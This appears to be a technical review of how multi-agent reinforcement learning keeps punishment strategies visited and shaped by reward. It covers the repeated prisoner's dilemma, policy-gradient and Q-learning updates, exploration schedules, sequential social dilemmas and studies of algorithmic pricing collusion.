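# Training methods that keep sanction states visited and shaped by reward

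## Why reward stops shaping punishments that are never used

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment, and each learns by trial and error to collect more reward. An agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each available action in each situation, or state. When the agents' interests partly conflict, training sometimes leads them to cooperate because each would be punished by the others for defecting. This threat is what the agents would do in a *sanction state*, where another agent has just defected and the agent can choose whether to punish it.

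If the threat of punishment works, nobody defects, and the sanction state stops occurring. Reinforcement learning corrects behaviour only through experience, so reward no longer shapes how the agents would respond to a defection. The punishment may then persist, fade or turn into something else without affecting the agents' scores.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The simplest game with this problem has two agents who choose at the same moment to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other agent does. Over many rounds, an agent can base its move on earlier ones, so defection can have consequences. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much those consequences count. A point one round from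 now is worth γ points now, and a point two rounds from now is worth γ².

Researchers often let the agents remember only the last round, which has four possible outcomes. A strategy is then a list of four moves. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) counts 16 such strategies, and four of them come up constantly:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the agent itself defected | After both defected |
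|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last move. The usual form of grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects forever. The version with one round of memory cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. If two agents use it and one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

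Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates how patient an agent must be for these threats to deter it. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns 3/(1−γ), while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1−γ), so cooperation is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/2. Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly and needs γ ≥ 2/3, because an agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5/(1−γ²). Win-stay, lose-shift is milder still at these payoffs. A defection earns 5 and then 1, the same sum as two rounds of 3, so any discounting leaves the defector ahead.

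### How reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods store a policy in adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly nudge them to raise expected reward. After the agent has played for a while, the method estimates, for each state the agent visited, how much better or worse an action does than the agent's average from that state. This difference is the action's *advantage*. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely.

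Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact size of the nudge for a policy with one parameter θ for each action a in each state s:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here V is the expected discounted reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and A(s,a) is the advantage of that action. d(s) is the *visitation frequency* of state s, the share of steps the agent spends there under its current policy, with early steps weighted more heavily because of discounting. Apart from the constant and the action's probability, the push on an action is visitation frequency times advantage.

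If the advantages are equal, a state that takes up one step in ten thousand therefore gets a thousandth of the gradient of a state that takes up one step in ten. A state that is never visited gets no gradient, however valuable punishing there would be. In practice nobody computes d(s). The samples come from the states the agent passes through, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, so a state that never comes up supplies none. The action's probability also matters, because an agent that has almost stopped punishing gets almost no gradient toward resuming, even where defections are common.

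Agarwal and colleagues describe a state's low visitation frequency, d(s), as a reduced learning rate for that state. For a single agent in a fixed environment, they prove that exact gradient steps lead to the best policy if training can start in every state, and they leave open whether this holds otherwise. One variant, the natural policy gradient, rescales the update so that d(s) drops out of the formula. Reward still does not shape an unused punishment under this variant, because the update still depends on the advantage, and an agent that never enters the state has no data to estimate it.

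Q-learning works differently but runs into the same obstacle. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward that follows each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and explores at random with a small probability ε. After each step it corrects one entry, by a rule that *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) sets out (with δ for the discount factor):

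$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The update leaves every other entry unchanged, so a state that the agent has never visited keeps the initial estimate the designer gave it.

The starting values in an agent's table can determine which strategy it ends up playing. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) reports simulations of a game in which cooperating is each agent's better move in a single round, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. When the exploration rate began at 100%, the agents almost always learned to cooperate unconditionally. When it began at 2%, agents whose tables initially favoured win-stay, lose-shift still played it at the end in most trials.

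In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in a larger game, where each seller chose among 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous period. Setting high prices on both sides corresponds to mutual cooperation, and undercutting the rival corresponds to defection. As exploration faded, the sellers' experience shrank to a few price combinations. The rest of each seller's Q-table covered *off-path* states, which do not arise when all agents follow their current policies. Those entries kept their starting values or reflected a handful of samples. If thin experience is the cause, spreading the same training over more states should weaken coordination, and it did. When sellers chose among 200 prices instead of 15, average prices fell from 0.64 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is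 the monopoly price.

A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update for one state also changes its outputs for others. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study this side effect, known as churn. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that the preferred action changed in about 10% of states per update, and still in about 5% late in training, when performance had levelled off. A network's response in an unvisited punishment state therefore keeps changing, whereas a table entry would stay fixed. Tang and Berseth show that this change depends partly on how closely the network relates the trained state to the untrained one. A network trained only on mutual cooperation might thus carry cooperation over into a sanction state that resembles it, though their experiments do not test this case.

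In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) reports that neural pricing agents that had learned to punish tended to keep punishing until their replay buffer, the store of past experience they train on, held only identical experiences.

### Two conditions for a lasting punishment

Reward maintains a punishment only if two factors in the policy-gradient formula are positive. The first, d(s), is positive only if the sanction state occurs. The second, the advantage of punishing, is positive only if punishing in that state leads to more reward than not punishing.

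Meeting one condition does not guarantee the other. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat with γ = 0.8, and one defects because of a *tremble*, a random departure from its preferred action. If the victim punishes, the two take turns defecting, which is worth 13.9 points to the victim. If it lets the defection pass, mutual cooperation resumes immediately and is worth 15. Garrido-Merchán compares the same two totals for a would-be defector. More visits to this sanction state would therefore teach the agent to stop punishing. Under grim trigger, the victim does better by punishing, because the partner will defect in the next round regardless, so punishing earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

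*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a general result for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent gives up some payoff so that its partner gains more. When agents that remember one round explore rarely, only always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift can be best replies to themselves in every state. Tit-for-tat is not among them. Trembling-hand perfection, a standard refinement of equilibrium in game theory, also tests strategies against small errors.

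In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone's beliefs are right about what they observe but may be wrong about what never happens. In an example from the book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a would-be criminal commits no crime because he expects a witness to name him, so he never learns that the witness would have lied.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on punishment comes from richer games called *sequential social dilemmas*, in which cooperating takes a series of actions over many steps. Everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent is tempted to defect. Two of the standard examples come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), a study of agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards. In both games, five agents move around a grid, see only their surroundings, and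 earn 1 point for each apple they collect.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field supplied by a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth of apples, and beyond a certain level none appear. Each episode starts past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward in itself. A defector stays in the field and eats the apples that grow because others clean.

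In *Harvest*, which has no cleaning, apples regrow faster where other apples are close by. The chance per step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents cooperate by leaving apples on the ground, and a defector takes them before the episode ends at step 1,000.

In both games an agent can fire a fining beam at another. If the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. If it misses, neither loses any. A hit is an example of *costly punishment*, an action that lowers both another agent's reward and the punisher's own. Each hit removes 51 points from the *collective return*, the total reward that the task gives to all agents, which is as much as 51 apples add.

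Both conditions are harder to meet here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A sanction state requires a defector within reach of the beam, and the would-be punisher has to recognise defection from what it sees. The punisher loses reward as soon as it fines, but it benefits only if the target later changes its behaviour, and it shares any benefit with three bystanders. The ordinary policy-gradient agents that Hughes and colleagues used for comparison failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

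### The forced-deviation test

Agents can score highly whether or not they threaten punishment. Frick notes that proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, brought sellers more than 80% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit within about 5,000 periods. These sellers priced high whatever their rival did.

To find out how agents would respond to a defection, researchers force one agent to defect and record what the others do. Frick turns learning off so that the test does not train the agents. The agents first play for 50 periods so that their behavior can settle. One agent is then forced to set the price that earns the most against its rival's last price. This lasts for one period, after which both agents follow their own policies again. Frick compares the deviator's profits over 100 periods with its profits in a run without the deviation. After 50,000 periods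 of training, 36% of the forced deviations did not increase the deviator's profits.

A rival's price cut after being undercut is weaker evidence of learned punishment than it appears. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to undercut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and the undercut lost money in 92% of them. But the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs when they forced a seller to raise its price. They also matched the sellers with a scripted grim-trigger partner that began by cooperating, and 77% of the sellers undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. A seller that planned its deviations optimally against the partner it had trained with would have earned 17.5% more on average.

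A convincing test therefore needs a harmless deviation, to show that the response is specific to defection, and more than one way of defecting. Frick partly met the second requirement by repeating the deviation for five periods. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when made once, 83% were still unprofitable when repeated. This is a much narrower search than computing the best possible deviation.

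### Which methods act on which condition

Most training methods for maintaining punishment act mainly on one of the two conditions, but pools with defecting partners can act on both, depending on the partner. A *fixed defector* defects however the agent responds, so it produces sanction states but gives the agent no later gain from punishing it. A *responsive partner*, whose later behaviour depends on whether the agent punished it, can also make punishing increase the agent's later reward.

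| Method | What the designer does | Makes the sanction state occur | Makes reward favour punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting exploration | Keeps some random actions throughout training | Yes | No |
| Pools with defecting partners | Adds agents that defect | Yes | Only if the partners respond to punishment |
| Leagues | Trains opponents to find and exploit weaknesses | Yes | Only if the opponents respond to punishment |
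| Schedules, resets and replay | Returns training to situations after a defection | Yes | No |
| Inequity aversion | Subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards | Not directly | Yes, when the defector is ahead |
| Reciprocity bonuses | Rewards agents for answering in kind | Not directly | Yes |
| Norm-based and learned sanctions | Rewards enforcement of a group's rules, or lets agents learn what to sanction | Not directly | Yes |

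## When a visited sanction state teaches agents to punish, and when it teaches them not to

Whether extra visits to a sanction state strengthen a punishment or remove it depends mainly on how the defector reacts.

### The reform condition

Suppose an agent can give up c points to punish a partner that has just defected. If the partner cooperates from the next round on, the agent gains g points in each of those rounds compared with continued defection. With discount factor γ, these gains are worth g(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or gγ/(1−γ).

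Some partners would reform anyway, so only the difference that punishment makes counts. Let q be the chance that the partner reforms after punishment minus the chance that it reforms without it. Punishing pays if

$$q\,g\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > c$$

With c = 1, g = 2 and γ = 0.9, a lasting reform is worth 18 points, so q must exceed 1/18, or about 0.056. A less patient agent with γ = 0.5 values the same reform at 2 points and needs q above 0.5. The threshold for q also rises if reform is short-lived. If the partner has a 50% chance of relapsing after each cooperative round, reform is worth about 3.3 points at γ = 0.9, and q must exceed 0.31.

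Let D be the reward an agent expects to gain by punishing minus the reward it gives up by doing so. For an agent that punishes with probability p, the advantage of punishing is (1−p)D. The policy-gradient update to punishing is therefore proportional to d(s) · p(1−p) · D, where d(s) is how often the agent visits state s. More frequent visits make the update larger, but only the sign of D determines whether punishing becomes more or less likely.

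### Three partners

A fixed defector has q = 0, so D = −1 when c = 1. Long training against such a partner teaches the agent to stop punishing.

A cooperator that defected because of a tremble also has q = 0, because it would have resumed cooperating anyway. An agent that always punishes can mistake this return to cooperation for an effect of punishment, but one that sometimes lets the defection pass will find that cooperation follows then too. If the partner retaliates, q is negative, as when two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating defections. This case matters a lot in practice because, once agents have learned to cooperate, most of the remaining defections are trembles.

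A responsive partner might reform 30% of the time after punishment and 10% of the time without it. Then q = 0.2, and an agent that gives up 1 point to punish gets back 3.6 points on average.

An agent that cannot tell its partners apart learns from their average behaviour. If the responsive partner commits one defection in ten and fixed defectors commit the rest, the average q is 0.02, and reward favours leaving every defection unpunished. Reward would favour punishment only if the responsive partner committed at least 28% of the defections. The composition of a mixed pool (a training set of learning agents and fixed policies) therefore matters as well as the amount of defection in it.

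### When punishing is the best reply in its own right

The reform condition treats punishment as a sacrifice of reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent punishes by defecting, and the reward it gives up, c, depends on the partner's next move. A grim-trigger partner will defect again regardless, so c is −1 and the agent gains by punishing even though q is 0.

When both agents play win-stay, lose-shift, punishment also restores cooperation. The defector earned a high payoff, so it defects again. If the victim defects too, it earns 1 in that round and 3 in every later round, whereas cooperating once more earns it 0 and leaves it in the same situation. Punishing immediately therefore earns 1 + 2γ more than waiting a round, or 2.8 points at γ = 0.9.

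A punishment can be worth carrying out and still fail to deter, as with win-stay, lose-shift at prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) derives when each strategy is a best reply to itself in every state. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator falls from 5 to 4, win-stay, lose-shift meets this condition when the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

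With grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, visits to the sanction state reinforce punishment. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) notes that Q-learning can reach a pair of such strategies that are best replies to each other if the agents keep taking every action in every state and one agent starts from a suitable strategy. Robert Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can make strategies of this kind evolutionarily stable.

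The exception does not automatically apply to a separate fine, such as the beam in Cleanup, where the punisher loses 1 point whatever the target does next. Fining is a best reply only if it improves how others later treat the punisher. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* applies a general condition from the economist Dilip Abreu to Q-learners: at every step, including those during a punishment, the gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from the punishment that follows. An agent that fails to carry out its part of a punishment is then punished itself.

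### Punishment at a loss and at a profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, varied whether an agent gained from punishing a defector. They trained populations of five deep Q-network agents, which use a neural network instead of a Q-table. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, with a chance to punish after each round. The researchers repeated every experiment 20 times.

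An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a reward, which was 7 points under one scheme (a net loss of 3) and 12 under the other (a net gain of 2). The researchers tested direct punishment of an agent's own partner, third-party punishment by bystanders, and both together. They ran each version with and without letting agents choose partners by reputation.

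With the net loss, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection, as did a comparison population with neither punishment nor partner selection. With the net gain, all populations learned to cooperate.

The failure occurred even though the agents had ample exposure to sanction states. Defections were common in the losing populations, and the networks that decided whether to punish still acted at random 20% of the time at the end of training. The agents therefore kept trying punishment in sanction states and losing 3 points each time.

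The design also left q close to zero. Under direct punishment, the network that chose between cooperating and defecting received only the two players' last moves as input, so it had no information about whether its partner had punished it. Punishment could change its behaviour only gradually, by lowering its estimate of the reward from defecting. Ordinary Q-learning has no term for the effect of an agent's action on another agent's learning, so the punisher was unlikely to credit its punishments with that change.

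The successful scheme shows that a direct payment can replace the missing benefit. It doesn't show that agents learned to punish for the sake of reform, since a punisher gained 2 points even if the defector never changed. As cooperation spread, agents had few chances to earn the payment. With direct punishment, cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350, and by episode 475 punishment had fallen to the lowest level of any version. When agents could not choose their partners, small cycles of free-riding and renewed punishment appeared after episode 750. Third-party punishment produced somewhat more cooperation but less total reward, because agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.

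### Algorithms that estimate the partner's response

One remedy is to make an agent forecast how punishment will change the others. *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008) presents an early algorithm of this kind. Its agents played a many-player prisoner's dilemma and could then give up 0.1 of their reward to punish a defector. In the basic version, each agent watched one neighbour on a ring. The penalty was large enough that a 20% chance of receiving it made cooperation the better choice.

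The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the probability that the neighbour cooperates, μ̂. For each action the agent might take, it projects recent change forward:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{next}} = \hat\mu_t + \frac{\hat\mu_t-\hat\mu_{t-10}}{10}\times\frac{n}{10}$$

Here n is the number of times the agent took that action in the last ten rounds. The agent then considers punishing more often, punishing less often or keeping its policy unchanged, and chooses the option with the highest expected reward under the forecast.

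As a baseline, 't Hoen and colleagues ran the same algorithm without the forecast. In groups of four, the baseline agents stopped punishing and then stopped cooperating. The agents with the forecast reached nearly full cooperation, and their probability of punishing a defection settled around 0.5. They typically punished too much at first, then cut back until the reward lost through reduced cooperation exceeded the reward saved by punishing less. The result did not depend on how often the agents cooperated or punished at the start.

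Cooperation was nearly complete in groups of up to 20 and lower in larger ones. Groups of 256 did better when each agent could watch and punish ten others, though learning took longer. In all these runs, agents lost little by punishing compared with the reward for full cooperation, which was 1 point per agent in a group of four and 30 points per agent in a group of 256.

Against a partner whose policy never changes, the forecast change is zero and the algorithm stops favoring punishment, as the reform condition requires. But the forecast estimates q imperfectly, because it attributes most of any change in the partner to the agent's most frequent recent action, whatever the actual cause. The experiments also paired foresighted agents only with each other.

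A more recent method, from *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), uses a fixed rule to decide when to give up punishing. It divides play into time windows and counts punishment as ineffective in a window if the partner's defections did not fall. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of ineffective windows. Windows with very low defection always count as effective, so successful deterrence does not lower the probability of punishing.

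Against a partner that always defected, the agent punished often at first and then less. When Tang and colleagues fixed the probability of punishing at 1, the agent kept giving up reward to punish that partner. The same change made almost no difference when the agents trained with one another. In a berry-collecting game with 12 agents, collective reward was 438.8 with the fixed probability and 439.3 with the adaptive one. Under most of the comparison methods that gave agents an ordinary punishing action, the agents did not learn to punish effectively.

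In this method the rule, rather than the learned policy, determines when to punish, so reward does not have to sustain the punishment. The rule shares a weakness with the 2008 forecast, because it counts any fall in defections as a success for punishment, even one that would have happened anyway.

### How noise wears away a costly threat

Economists had studied this kind of unlearning in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to split a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. Refusing a low offer punishes the proposer, but leaves the responder with nothing too. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) analysed a version with two possible offers. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1.

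Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept a low one. The threat of refusal deters low offers as long as y is below 2/3. Gale and colleagues assume that strategies spread in a population according to how well they do. Acceptance of low offers then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(1-x)$$

The last factor, 1−x, is the frequency of low offers, and an agent that refuses one loses 1 point. Like the policy-gradient push, the rate therefore depends on how often the situation occurs, how mixed the current behaviour is, and how much reward is at stake. When every offer is high, the pressure disappears, and a threat to refuse low offers can survive unused.

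Noise changes this. If a few proposers choose at random, low offers keep appearing, responders who refuse them keep losing money, and the threat erodes. Random choices among responders work the other way, because they keep bringing back some who refuse. When both kinds of noise are small, the two effects can balance near x = 1 only if

$$\frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}$$

where δ_R and δ_P are the noise levels of responders and proposers. For y between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is never below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. The threat therefore survives only if responders are about six times as noisy as proposers. With 1% noise in both populations it collapsed, and with 1% among proposers and 10% among responders it could persist.

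Even then, random replacement rather than reward maintains the threat, and only if the random behaviour is punitive enough. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, responders who refused half the time would no longer deter low offers, and this kind of random replacement could not maintain the threat at any ratio.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with 40 units to divide. Proposers settled on offering 9 units when their noise was 1% and the responders' was 10%, but only 2 when the levels were reversed. Gale and colleagues argue that responders would tend to be noisier because people take less care when little is at stake. A responder who rarely sees a low offer, they say, loses little by handling it badly. When they made noise depend on the stakes, proposers settled on 9 units in all 16 parameter settings they report. Reinforcement-learning agents usually share one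 exploration schedule, so the punishers don't get this extra noise.

Training also puts little pressure on an agent to unlearn a threat if punishing barely reduces its reward. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of agents, with each agent selling 100 units of the same asset over ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both, so both did better by holding back early sales. The researchers then forced one agent to make a first trade that would have been profitable if the other had kept to its usual schedule. The other agent sold faster over the next four steps. In all 10,000 paired comparisons, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. The punisher earned about as much on average as it would have by not reacting.

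During training, first trades like the forced one became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, yet the final agents still punished them. Koulouris and Campajola also found nearby selling schedules that would have earned the punisher more and hurt the deviator less. Reward therefore favoured a milder response, but the harsher one cost the punisher little and deviations were becoming rarer, so the agents may have had too little incentive to abandon it.

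## Lasting exploration: keeping defection alive by chance

The simplest way to keep sanction states occurring is to have every agent occasionally act at random throughout training. Cooperators then sometimes defect by accident, and the others get practice at responding. This needs no extra agents and no change to the reward. But an agent can learn whether punishing is worthwhile only by comparing the reward from punishing with the reward from not punishing, and random actions allow that comparison much less often than they produce defections.

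### Ways of keeping agents random

Under ε-greedy exploration, the usual method in Q-learning, an agent picks uniformly among all its actions with probability ε. Most experiments let ε decay to zero, usually as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts rounds and β sets the speed. A permanent floor stops the decay at a small value, such as 0.02. With two actions, half of the random picks are the preferred action, so this floor produces a tremble in 1% of rounds.

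In a pair that has learned to cooperate, each agent then sees its partner defect about once in 100 rounds. The agent must also try its less preferred response to find out whether its usual one is right. It does so in one sanction state out of 100, or once in 10,000 rounds. Simultaneous trembles are equally rare. With a learning rate of 0.15, a Q-table entry needs about 20 updates before its starting value counts for less than 4%. For the less preferred response, that takes about 200,000 rounds.

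A fading schedule runs out of such trials early. With β = 0.0001, a partner trembles about 5,000 times in an endless run, but fewer than 100 of those trembles come after round 40,000. After that point, the expected number of times the agent tries its less preferred response to a lone defection is only 0.4. A floor of 0.02 adds four trials every 40,000 rounds.

Boltzmann exploration ties the chance of each action to its estimated value:

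$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

At temperature T = 0 the agent always takes the best action, so a designer who wants lasting exploration keeps T above zero. The agent then makes a mistake less often the more payoff it loses by it. This is a problem when the purpose is to keep defections happening, because a stronger deterrent is practised less. Take the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, γ = 0.9 and T = 0.2, and ignore the effect of later trembles. A defection against win-stay, lose-shift loses the defector 0.8 points, and an agent makes this mistake in 1.8% of rounds. Against grim trigger the same defection loses 17 points and practically never happens.

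Policy-gradient methods usually add an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading choices more evenly, with a weight τ. This adds a second term to the push towards punishing, where p is again the probability of punishing and D the net reward from it:

$$d(s)\;p(1-p)\left[D+\tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

The logarithm is large when punishment is rare, so the agent never quite stops punishing. The push is zero at p = 1/(1+e^(−D/τ)), which is also the probability under Boltzmann exploration at temperature τ. With D = −1 and τ = 0.5, the agent still punishes 12% of the time, even though each punishment loses it a point. It will fine cooperators just as often if that also loses a point, so the bonus preserves punishment but doesn't direct it at defectors. Because d(s) multiplies the whole expression, the bonus has no effect in a state that never occurs. It helps mainly by making the agent sometimes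 defect in the state after mutual cooperation.

### What trembles do to an equilibrium

Game theorists rule out threats that nobody would want to carry out by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but a strategy can still include a bad response to a move that is never played. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1975, called trembling-hand perfection. *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) gives a formal definition. The game is altered so that every player must take each available action with probability at least ε at every decision point. An equilibrium of the original game passes the test if it is a limit of equilibria of these altered games as ε approaches zero.

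A permanent floor trains agents in one of these altered games. A fading schedule more closely resembles the whole sequence, but the theorist solves each altered game exactly before lowering ε, while learners have only their own experience. Halving ε makes follow-up trembles four times as rare, so an agent would need four times as many rounds at each stage as at the one before to collect the same number of trials, but the exponential schedule gives every halving the same number of rounds.

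Bernasconi and colleagues avoid the shortage of experience, but only by working through the entire game tree instead of learning from sampled play. Their algorithm combines a shrinking floor with an entropy-like term that must vanish faster than the floor, and they prove that it reaches a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, where the players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

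Mistakes can protect a cooperative strategy from gradual replacement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If nobody ever errs, an unconditional cooperator does as well among tit-for-tat players as they do, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Boyd (1989) showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a constant chance of error can prevent this. With errors, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs, so a rival strategy does worse if it departs from the best response after any of them. A strategy that is the best response to itself after every sequence is therefore evolutionarily stable.

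Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this condition because an agent whose partner defects by mistake does better to ignore the defection than to punish it, but Boyd found that a modified version meets it. In one well-known modification, contrite tit-for-tat, an agent that defected by mistake keeps cooperating while its partner punishes it, so the retaliation ends after one round. Unconditional defection also meets the condition. Mistakes can therefore help maintain a good punishment once agents use it, but they do not help agents move from mutual defection to cooperation.

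Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, explain why some false beliefs about punishment persist despite a good deal of experimenting. They compare two superstitions that might deter crime, one of which is that lightning strikes criminals. If people believe this, patient and rational young people will commit a few crimes to test it, learn that crime doesn't affect their chance of being struck, and keep committing crimes.

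The other superstition comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person leapt into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the accused's house, and if the accused escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death. An accuser who believes that the river drowns only the guilty will not accuse the innocent. The accuser would have to make a false accusation to learn that this belief is wrong, and in Fudenberg and Levine's model an accuser can act only after a crime. Since crimes are rare, the accuser could seldom use that knowledge, so even a patient accuser does not seek it.

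A single departure from normal behaviour can show that the belief about lightning is false, but the belief about the river takes two departures to test. Fudenberg and Levine prove their result for games in which each player moves at most once along any path, but sanction states have the same structure. A would-be defector can learn from one tremble whether punishment follows, but the punisher learns whether punishing was worthwhile only if it departs from its usual response after another player has defected, which is the once-in-10,000 event.

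Fudenberg and Levine's learners experiment only when the knowledge is worth having, whereas an ε-greedy agent experiments regardless. If ε never falls below a fixed positive minimum, the punisher will therefore eventually correct a mistaken belief about whether punishing increases its reward. If it does not, the punisher will then stop punishing.

### High prices with and without punishment

Most of the evidence on exploration and punishment comes from simulated sellers whose exploration fades to nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern. Two Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices, remembered the last pair of prices and had a discount factor of 0.95. Runs took between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle. The sellers' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to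 the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut, the rival cut its price too, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. Undercutting lost money in more than 95% of cases.

Grim trigger never appeared in these experiments, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to exploration. Under grim trigger, one seller would eventually defect by accident, and both would then be stuck in punishment until they happened to experiment their way out together, so only punishments that end can survive. In about half the sessions, each seller played a best response to the other in the states that came up. Even with exploration, very few sessions met that standard in all 225 states, although the average loss from wrong responses was under 2%.

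The kind of exploration matters as well as the amount. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, compared fading random exploration with optimistic initial values. An optimistic agent starts with estimates that are far too high and always takes the action that currently looks best. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it lowers that estimate and tries another price, until its estimates match what it has earned. After that, it has little reason to retry a price it abandoned when its rival was behaving differently.

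The sellers in this comparison offered identical goods that cost 1 to make, to customers willing to pay up to 2. They had 15 prices to choose from, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times. Sellers without memory cannot punish, so competitive pricing is their only equilibrium. Memoryless sellers that explored randomly almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while optimistic ones settled well above that. Optimistic sellers with one period of memory also kept prices high when they were too impatient for any future punishment to matter.

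Patient sellers that explored at random earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished forced price cuts. Memoryless or very impatient sellers with optimistic starting values did not punish them. High prices can therefore come from agents that missed a chance to undercut. The comparison does not show whether patient sellers with optimistic starting values learn to punish.

### The critics' case

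den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that Q-learning sellers reliably learn punishing strategies at all. They reduced the game to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which turns it into a prisoner's dilemma with 256 possible pairs of strategies. They then checked which pairs are best responses to each other when the rival explores at a constant rate. At a discount factor of 0.95, always defect qualifies at any ε. Grim trigger qualifies only below 0.515, and win-stay, lose-shift only below 0.292. If a partner acts at random too often, its next move depends too little on what the agent just did.

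In 1,000 runs with β = 0.0001, the results followed these limits closely. Win-stay, lose-shift began to spread only after ε fell below 0.292, at about round 12,300. Both sellers ended up playing it in 41% of runs, both played grim trigger in 2.4%, and both always defected in 3.6%. The remaining 53% or so settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Even so, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time across all runs. Fading ε more slowly raised the combined share of the two punishing equilibria to 55% at most, and fading it 100 times as fast cut that share to 1%.

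den Boer and colleagues also tried a constant ε of 0.1, which is well below both limits, and got substantially less collusion than with fading exploration. Two agents that start out defecting have to stumble into cooperation together. At ε = 0.1 this happens in one round out of 400, and further trembles can undo the progress before both agents have learned to value it. This is direct evidence against the idea that a permanent floor is enough to produce punishing cooperation.

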